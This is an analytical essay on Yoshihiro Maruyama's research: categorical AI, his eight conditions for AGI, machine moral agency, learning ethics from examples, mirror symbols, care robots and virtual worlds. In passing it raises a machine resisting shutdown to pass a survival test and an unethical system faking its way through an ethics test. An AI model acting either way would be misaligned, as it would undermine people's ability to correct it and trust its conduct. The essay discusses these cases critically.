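The score of a sentence is the sum of subjectᵢ × Mᵢⱼ × objectⱼ over all rows i and columns j. For "Alice likes Bob", every term is zero except 1 × 0.9 × 1, so the score is 0.9. For "Bob likes Alice", the score is 0.2. The words are the same, but the grammar determines which vector selects the row and which selects the column.

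The statistics matter when a new person is added. Suppose Carol's vector is (0.8, 0.6), somewhat closer to Alice's than to Bob's. "Carol likes Bob" then scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.72. The system has estimated this from Carol's resemblance to Alice, without any data on whom Carol likes.

Coecke and colleagues treat words such as "not" differently from nouns and verbs, whose numbers are supposed to come from data. They let a sentence point to "true" or "false" and represent "not" by a matrix that swaps the two. They write this matrix by hand, since they don't need text to find out what negation does.

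In a 2019 conference paper, Maruyama called this work a paradigm of integrated AI and applied it to the cognitive biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky made famous. In their best-known example, people read a description of Linda, a politically active woman, and judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This is logically impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

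The 2010 paper was purely mathematical and left practical use for later, although Maruyama cites experiments from 2011 that support the model. The model has mostly lost its advantage over the statistical methods of its day, because modern language models easily distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice" without being given a grammar. A better argument for the 2010 model today is that people can see how it reaches its answers.

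### Why a combined system might be easier to verify

Maruyama emphasised this kind of advantage in *Categorical Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the AGI conference of October 2021. Its subtitle presents the integration of the two kinds of AI as a route to "Verifiable, Ethical, and Trustworthy AI" (Maruyama 2021). His reasoning, given a year earlier, was that statistical AI is good at producing answers and symbolic AI is good at checking them. Besides theorem proving, he cites work on safe learning, which uses a logical analysis of the states a machine can reach to identify a region where it can learn without danger.

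In the Alice example, anyone can check that the types cancel correctly and trace the score of 0.9 to a single cell of the table. But checking the grammar can't show that 0.9 is the right number, because that depends on the data. Proof checkers work well because mathematicians can state exactly what counts as a proof. Nobody has an equally exact definition of a correct medical diagnosis, so a symbolic component could verify only the parts of diagnosis that people can write down as rules.

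He also expected integrated AI to separate causes from correlations and to correct biases it had learned from data. He compares purely statistical AI to an obedient child who copies its parents' bad behaviour along with the good. The better such a system fits biased data, the more bias it learns, so he wants rules that specify what it should not learn.

Category theory appears only at the end of the 2020 paper. Maruyama hopes it can unite many of these approaches as "Categorical AI", but calls building integrated AI a "highly non-trivial issue". The published abstract of *Symbolic and Statistical Theories of Cognition* goes further and describes the categorical approach as arguably the most promising one. The paper makes a stronger case that a combination would be useful than that it has to be categorical. Markov logic networks, for instance, were developed without category theory.

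### Eight conditions for general intelligence

Maruyama presented his conditions for AGI on 24 June 2020, less than a month after OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-3. *The Conditions of Artificial General Intelligence* (2020) discusses eight characteristics: logic, autonomy, resilience, integrity, morality, emotion, embodiment and embeddedness.

Maruyama says in the paper's abstract that some of his conditions for general intelligence may be too strong and others too weak, and he doesn't offer them as a strict definition. A condition is too strong if it excludes things that are intelligent, as a requirement to have two hands would, and too weak if it admits things that aren't, as a requirement to do arithmetic would admit a pocket calculator. The admission is sensible, but it leaves the reader to work out which conditions are too strong and which are too weak. One way is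 to ask whether a system without a given characteristic could still handle the broad range of tasks that humans can.

Logic passes this test most clearly. A system that could not draw conclusions would fail at law, engineering and planning a holiday. This does not prove that it needs a separate symbolic component, because the ability to reason is distinct from the mechanism that produces it. Some resilience also seems essential, since a system that fails whenever something unexpected happens isn't general. Integrity is harder to place because long tasks require it if it means internal consistency, but it belongs with morality if it means honesty.

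Philosophers still disagree about whether general intelligence requires autonomy. A later commentary in *Nature* compared language models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked, and argued that a system can be intelligent without setting its own goals. It added that autonomy matters for moral responsibility but is not "constitutive of intelligence". In Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a philosopher objects that the claim at issue is that autonomy is necessary for general intelligence, not that it is constitutive of it. A person needs a heart to be intelligent, for example, but having one is no part of what intelligence is. The objection matters for Maruyama's list because a "condition" could be either something intelligence requires or part of what intelligence is.

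Embodiment means having a body, and embeddedness means being situated in surroundings and responding to them. Whether general intelligence requires embodiment depends on whether "tasks" includes physical ones, since a plumber needs a body but a mathematician hardly does. The case for requiring embeddedness is stronger, because even office work depends on knowing who is asking and why. People acquire their intelligence through their bodies, but it doesn't follow that machines have to.

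Of the conditions for general intelligence, morality and emotion seem the least likely to belong in a definition. Morality describes a machine that people would want to have, but a successful swindler can be highly intelligent without it. Emotion describes a machine that resembles people. A machine nurse would have to recognise distress, but it is much less clear that it would have to feel any. In *Symbolic and Statistical Theories of Cognition*, however, Maruyama writes that ethical behaviour may itself be part of intelligence.

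People often build their values into definitions of AGI. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart find in *Unsocial Intelligence* that these definitions rest on a wide range of incompatible values and assumptions. The values behind Maruyama's list are at least easy to see.

The list makes more sense in light of the new Turing-type test he proposes at the end of the paper, which is based on the view that intelligence is for survival. To survive, an organism needs to act on its own, recover from damage and cope with its surroundings, and an emotion like fear helps. Several conditions that look optional for solving problems are therefore close to essential for survival.

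But survival is a poor measure of general intelligence. Cockroaches survive well, and a program that can prove theorems is good at mathematics even if it would be helpless without its data centre. Engineers might also hesitate to train machines for such a test, since resisting being switched off would help a machine survive.

Maruyama does not think one test is enough. In the other 2020 paper, he proposes a Verification Turing Test, in which a system must give answers and verify them, and an Ethical Turing Test, in which people try to mislead it with biased data or reasoning. He anticipates the objection, similar to the Chinese Room, that a very clever but unethical system could pass the ethical test by pretending. He answers that nobody has a reliable test for human beings either, which is true, although people have much more experience of judging one another than machines.

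### From conditions to working systems

The later papers move from what AGI is to how to build it. In *The Artificial Scientist*, Bennett and Maruyama (2021) ask what it would take to build a machine scientist, a question close to the aims of the Moonshot project on laboratory robots. They compare logicist, emergentist and universalist approaches to AGI. In this field, "logicist" usually refers to systems that reason with explicit rules, and "emergentist" to systems in which intelligence arises from many simple parts, as in a neural network. "Universalist" refers to mathematical ideals such as Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an agent that considers every computable explanation of what it observes and favours the simpler ones. No computer could run AIXI exactly. They conclude in the abstract that a unified or hybrid approach is necessary, and that the two theories they explore meet this need only "to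 some degree". A scientist is a good test case for Maruyama's view, since science involves both finding patterns in data and working out what a theory implies.

*Computing with Categories in Machine Learning* (Sennesh, Xu and Maruyama, 2023) presents DisCoPyro, a working software framework that uses category theory. It treats a program as a diagram of boxes joined by wires, where each box is an operation and each wire carries a certain type of data. Category theory supplies the rules for which boxes can be joined, and the system uses statistical learning to find a suitable diagram.

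One application of DisCoPyro is to variational autoencoders, neural networks that compress an item such as an image into a short code and then rebuild it approximately. DisCoPyro can learn the structure of the program that does this as well as its numerical parameters. Working out the best explanation for each new item from scratch would be slow, so DisCoPyro uses amortised inference, in which a network learns to make good guesses quickly.

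This paper meets the standard that Maruyama set in his attack on the theory of consciousness. The objects are types of data, the maps are programs, and combining maps means running one program after another. The paper also compares DisCoPyro's performance with that of other models, including ones that mix neural and symbolic methods. It presents DisCoPyro's link to AGI as speculation, which seems right for a tool of this kind.

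*Category Theory for Artificial General Intelligence*, which Maruyama wrote with Tom Xu and Vincent Abbott, followed at the AGI conference in Seattle in August 2024. Other researchers are also pursuing the categorical approach. Mahadevan's *Rethinking AI* (2026), for example, proposes a new foundation for AI based on categories and functors, which are maps between categories.

*Towards a Category-theoretic Comparative Framework for Artificial General Intelligence*, a March 2026 working paper by De los Riscos, Corbacho and Arbib, briefly mentions Maruyama's work. The paper aims to provide a common mathematical language for comparing AGI designs, from reinforcement learning to AIXI. It separates a system's layout from the way each part does its job, as a car factory can fix the order of assembly without specifying whether a person or a robot tightens the bolts. Its survey of earlier research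 groups Maruyama's 2023 and 2024 papers with three by other people. It describes all five as valid attempts at specific capabilities but says they "lack overall generality".

Some of the mathematics used by De los Riscos and colleagues resembles Maruyama's logic, but they do not build on either paper. In their framework, a constraint on one part of a design can be carried back along a map to another part, just as a hyperdoctrine carries predicates back along maps between types. Both constructions belong to a standard branch of category theory, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence. The criticism of the 2023 paper is reasonable, because DisCoPyro is a method for learning structure, not a general theory of AGI. The new framework is broader but less developed in practice. It concentrates on abstract designs and only sketches how to implement an agent, whereas Sennesh, Xu and Maruyama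 had a system they could test.

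## Moral agency, empathetic machines and care robots

In Canberra, Maruyama came into contact with Humanising Machine Intelligence, a large research project on AI ethics led by the philosopher Seth Lazar. The project brought philosophers and social scientists together with computer scientists, and at its launch ANU promised it over $1.5 million a year for at least three years. With funding from the Moonshot programme, Maruyama wrote *Moral Philosophy of Artificial General Intelligence* for the AGI conference of October 2021, and in it he thanks Lazar for mentoring and guidance.

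The project's stated aim was AI that represents "Australian values". Lazar said this did not assume a single set of Australian values, because Australians disagree about morality and settle their disagreements through democracy, which includes public discussion and press scrutiny as well as voting. He wanted the values in AI to be democratically legitimate. According to UT Austin (2023), the project's director by 2023 was Lexing Xie, an ANU computer scientist. Her research included a tool that draws a cartoon strip of the changes people make to a dataset before training a model on it.

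Maruyama asked whether a machine could itself be a moral agent, able to act for moral reasons, whereas Lazar was mainly concerned with which values engineers should build into machines.

### Agency, responsibility and punishment

Maruyama starts from a February 2017 proposal by the European Parliament, which asked the European Commission to consider, as a long-term option, making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing any damage they cause. In his abstract, Maruyama describes this as a proposal to grant personhood to autonomous AI, which sounds more definite than it was. By October 2020, a year before the conference, the Parliament had decided that AI systems did not need legal personality.

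The philosophical question doesn't depend on the policy. Maruyama writes in his abstract that legal punishment requires moral responsibility, which in turn requires moral agency. Suppose a delivery robot runs over a pedestrian's foot. If the robot is not a moral agent, it cannot be morally responsible, and a court should not punish it. Even if it is a moral agent, it may be blameless for that particular act, for instance because somebody deceived it.

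Compensation falls outside this order because the law often makes an owner pay for damage even when nobody has done anything wrong. The Parliament's proposal concerned such payments. A robot's insurance could pay for the pedestrian's treatment without the robot being a moral agent.

Maruyama turns to Immanuel Kant, David Hume and P. F. Strawson to decide whether AI could have moral agency. Kant based morality on reason, so a Kantian agent follows a principle because it recognises that the principle binds every rational being. This doesn't require a human body, so a machine might qualify if it accepted the principle for itself and did not merely obey its programmer. Hume based morality on feeling. On his view, people condemn cruelty because of what they feel when they see it, so a machine with no feelings could not be a moral agent, however well it argued.

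In a lecture published in 1962, Strawson looked at how people treat one another and connected responsibility with attitudes such as resentment and gratitude, which people suspend towards, for example, a very young child. His account raises the question of whether it could ever make sense to resent a robot, rather than just be annoyed with it as one is with a printer.

Maruyama discusses his Ethical Turing Test, in which people try to mislead a machine, and a "Moral Chinese Room". By analogy with Searle's original Chinese Room, one can imagine a person who answers moral questions from a rulebook and gives excellent advice without knowing why cruelty is wrong. Maruyama also distinguishes Weak from Strong Moral AI, presumably meaning systems that behave as moral agents do and systems that are moral agents. This echoes Searle's distinction between programs that simulate a mind and programs that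 would actually have one.

How much the difference matters depends on the purpose. A hospital that buys a robot to hand out medicine mainly needs it to behave well, so a test of behaviour is the right kind of evidence. The difference is crucial for punishment, since there seems little point in punishing something that only imitates remorse.

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List approaches the problem through organisations. He counts something as an intentional agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and uses those representations to pursue its goals by acting on its surroundings. A driverless car that registers a blocked road and takes another route to the station arguably meets all three conditions, as does a company. Economists explain what firms do by treating them as agents with goals, and List argues that if they cannot explain it otherwise, they have a provisional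 reason to think the agency is real.

Moral agency requires more than intentional agency, but List tentatively concludes that AI systems, like companies, might under certain conditions be responsible moral agents. He thinks regulators should allow autonomous systems into high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, or if somebody else has agreed to take on the liability. He brings in consciousness only when asking whether people might one day owe AI systems a stronger moral status.

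The comparison can also count against the idea that machines can be responsible. List cites Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who deny that either robots or collectives can be morally responsible. A company also has people in it who understand moral reasons and can feel ashamed of what the company did, while an AI system may have no such people. List's case therefore seems stronger for legal responsibility, which companies already bear, than for the moral responsibility that Maruyama wants to establish first.

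Some philosophers take a position between Hume's and List's. They hold that a moral agent must act intentionally and autonomously and must respond to moral reasons, but need not be conscious. This makes the problem easier, but it does not answer the Moral Chinese Room argument, because it does not explain how responding to a moral reason differs from responding to the words people use to express it.

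### Learning ethics from examples

*Philosophical Specification of Empathetic Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Bennett and Maruyama, 2021) addresses the practical question of how a machine could learn to behave ethically. Michael Timothy Bennett was then working on a doctoral thesis at ANU. The paper appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems* in June 2022.

Bennett and Maruyama want ethical machines partly because human supervision works badly. In 2018 a self-driving Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian, and prosecutors later charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. The two researchers suspect that employers use human monitors as much to absorb liability as to prevent accidents. They imagine a job called the "Human Liability Sponge", whose holder watches hundreds of systems at once and takes the blame for all of them.

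Their own proposal begins with two sets. S contains every possible situation, and R contains every possible response, including doing nothing. The ethical pairs form the set

D = {(s, r) ∈ S × R : (s, r) is ethical}.

A rule c generates the set D if c is true of exactly the pairs in D. A machine with only D could copy ethical behaviour without knowing the reasons for it, while a machine with c could work out what to do in a new situation and explain its choice. Bennett and Maruyama call c the machine's "intent" and want the machine to include c in every goal it pursues.

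Nobody can write out D, because there may be infinitely many situations, and Bennett and Maruyama think that writing c by hand is hopelessly complex. The machine therefore has to infer c from examples. Its teachers choose some situations and show it all the ethical responses to them. Many rules will usually fit all the examples, and Bennett and Maruyama choose the weakest, which is the one that implies as little as possible about what is ethical beyond those examples.

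Suppose a robot in a care home can tell a visitor about a resident's illness or keep quiet, and keeping quiet is always acceptable. In the first example, the resident has agreed to share the news and the visitor is her daughter, so telling is acceptable too. In the second, the resident has refused and the visitor is a neighbour, so telling is wrong. At least four rules fit both examples. The middle columns show when each rule lets the robot tell the visitor, and the last column gives the number of ethical pairs, including the four for keeping quiet.

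| Tell the visitor only if... | Agreed, daughter | Agreed, neighbour | Refused, daughter | Refused, neighbour | Pairs in D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the resident agreed or the visitor is family | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 7 |
| the resident agreed | Yes | Yes | No | No | 6 |
| the visitor is family | Yes | No | Yes | No | 6 |
| the resident agreed and the visitor is family | Yes | No | No | No | 5 |

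The first rule is the weakest, and it lets the robot tell the daughter against her mother's wishes. The teachers can correct this with a third example, in which the resident has refused, the visitor is her daughter, and telling is wrong. This example eliminates the first and third rules. The weaker of the remaining two is "tell the visitor only if the resident agreed", which is probably what the teachers had in mind.

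Bennett and Maruyama claim that the weakest rule identifies cause and effect, and would eliminate bias from mere correlations. This seems too strong. In the first two examples, the resident's consent and the visitor's being family always went together, so a preference for weak rules could not show which one mattered, but the third example did.

A bigger problem is that the weakest rule permits whatever the examples have not ruled out. Suppose all three examples took place on a Monday, and the robot can also express rules about days of the week. Then "tell the visitor only if the resident agreed or it is not Monday" fits every example and is even weaker. Under this rule, the robot could reveal residents' secrets without their agreement on any day except Monday. To prevent this, either the examples must be varied enough to exclude such rules, or the robot's language must be too limited to express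 them. Bennett and Maruyama assume that the examples are representative and treat what makes them representative as beyond the scope of the paper.

Bennett later tested the general idea in *The Optimal Choice of Hypothesis Is the Weakest, Not the Shortest* (2023). In experiments with binary arithmetic, the weakest rules extended correctly to new cases at 1.1 to 5 times the rate of the shortest ones, which is evidence that weakness can be a better guide than brevity. Arithmetic is an easier test than ethics, though, because its errors all count equally. In ethics, wrongly permitting something can be far worse than wrongly forbidding it, and a preference for weak rules errs towards permitting.

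Even a machine that learned perfectly would learn only what its teachers believe. Bennett and Maruyama want the machine to learn whatever the majority of a population would consider most ethical, with room to learn the views of smaller groups and individuals. But majorities can be badly wrong. In 1958, only 4% of Americans told Gallup that they approved of marriage between Black and white people, and a machine that learned the majority view from Americans at the time would have learned to disapprove as well.

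Bennett and Maruyama acknowledge this limit. They warn against letting a criminal organisation raise the machine, and say they study how to learn an existing norm, not where norms come from or how they could be justified. Lazar's standard of democratic legitimacy is more demanding than theirs because it requires people to debate and review their values. A machine that infers the majority's view from behaviour skips that stage.

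### Mirror symbols

A rule is useless to a machine that does not understand the words in it, and Bennett and Maruyama thought that the language models of the time lacked this understanding. They called OpenAI's GPT-3 "for all practical purposes, The Chinese Room", and took its failure at arithmetic with large numbers to show that it had memorised a few answers without learning to calculate.

The point about arithmetic is out of date, since by late 2026 AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The point about meaning doesn't depend on it, because a system could be superb at mathematics and still have no experience to connect with the word "pain".

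To remedy this, Bennett and Maruyama propose tying words to the machine's own sensors and movements. They draw on the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, who proposed that people think with stored fragments of perception. In a machine built this way, the word "horse" would call up records of how horses look, sound and behave, and the sight of a horse would call up the word. They define each such symbol as they defined ethics, with a set of appropriate pairs and a rule that generates the set. One pair for "horse" might be seeing a horse and saying the word, and another might be hearing the word and recalling the animal.

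Bennett and Maruyama use the term "mirror symbols" for rules that apply both when a machine does something and when it watches somebody else do it. The name comes from mirror neurons, brain cells that fire both when someone performs an action, such as grasping a cup, and when they see another person perform it. Bennett and Maruyama would also give the machine goals that approximate human drives such as hunger and the avoidance of pain. When it saw a person suffer, it would recall its own suffering and infer that the person wants the suffering to stop.

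This works only if the machine's drives and past experiences are similar enough to a person's, and they concede that building such drives "seems a very difficult proposition". The machine also has to keep track of whose suffering it is. Otherwise it would just catch the other person's distress, as a baby may start crying when it hears another baby cry. They do not claim that the machine would be conscious.

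Mirror symbols bring the design closer to Hume than to Kant, since the machine understands people partly through something like feeling. But understanding another person's distress does not guarantee kindness. A torturer also needs to know what hurts, and many people who feel uncomfortable on seeing a beggar respond by walking away instead of helping. In this design, restraint has to come mainly from the ethical rule c, which again depends on the teachers.

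Bennett and Maruyama also connect their proposal with the fear that AGI could threaten humanity's existence, which leads many researchers to study machine ethics. They suggest that ethical AI may require AGI, because a narrow system lacks the empathy and grasp of context that ethics demands, and they offer their specification as a possible blueprint for "Ethical AGI". If they are right, the machines best able to behave well could also do the most harm, which is a reason to solve the problem of unrepresentative examples before building one.

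### Care robots and artificial worlds

Yasuda and Maruyama (2024), in *Human-Robot Trust in the Age of Artificial General Intelligence*, start from Japan's falling birth rate and severe labour shortages. In the abstract, they argue that robots with AGI could contribute greatly to the care industry but also raise serious concerns about the relationship between people and machines. They analyse several forms of trust and propose ethical design principles to make robots more trustworthy.

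Trust in a care robot takes different forms. A resident may trust it to lift her out of bed without dropping her, which depends mostly on engineering, yet not trust it with a conversation about her will, which depends on who else can listen. According to Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users*, about 80% of users in a survey on home-care robots were willing to share information such as vital signs and voice recordings with healthcare professionals for research, but only 40–50% were comfortable sharing it with robotics companies. Limits on what the company can collect might close that gap, but a more capable robot would not.

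Yasuda and Maruyama's stated aim is to make robots more trustworthy, which is the right aim. Getting people to trust robots is not enough, because a charming robot could win their trust and still pass on their private conversations. Frail or lonely people would be the easiest to win over. Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López (2025) report in *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?* that some people see social care robots as a promising answer to a global care crisis, while others doubt that AI is adequate for the work.

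Maruyama also lists a "Dialogue on Longtermism" with T. Kira in the August 2024 issue of *Gendai Shisō*, though taking part does not imply that he is a longtermist. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future, over as much as millions of years, is a key moral priority of our time, or the most important one.

His clearest statement on governance comes in his other 2024 paper with Arisa Yasuda, *From Artificial General Intelligence to Artificial General Universe*. Yasuda and Maruyama propose an "Artificial General Universe", the ultimate form of the metaverse, or shared virtual world. An AGI would run it, and both AI agents and digitalised human beings would live in it. Since the laws of physics would not have to hold there, an AGI could even design a universe in which it performed at its best.

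In the abstract, Yasuda and Maruyama argue that such a universe would greatly amplify the ethical problems of AI. One is surveillance capitalism, the business of profiting from data about people's behaviour. The operator of a virtual world already processes everything that happens there, without having to install cameras or persuade people to carry phones, so people would have no privacy unless the operator chose to provide it. Yasuda and Maruyama call for measures to stop a "dystopian acceleration" of these problems from damaging human well-being, and describe this as a pivotal challenge of our time.

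They say ordinary AI ethics deals with problems caused by a single AI, and they contrast it with the ethics of a universe full of interacting AIs. The contrast is too sharp, since online markets and social networks already contain many automated systems that affect one another. But it identifies a hard case for Maruyama's order of agency, responsibility and punishment. If a thousand trading programs cause a crash that none of them aimed at, there may be no single agent to hold responsible. List's account of companies might not supply one either, because he excludes unorganised collections, such as the pedestrians on a street. Regulators would then have to assign liability to the people who own the programs or run the market, whether or not any machine is a moral agent.
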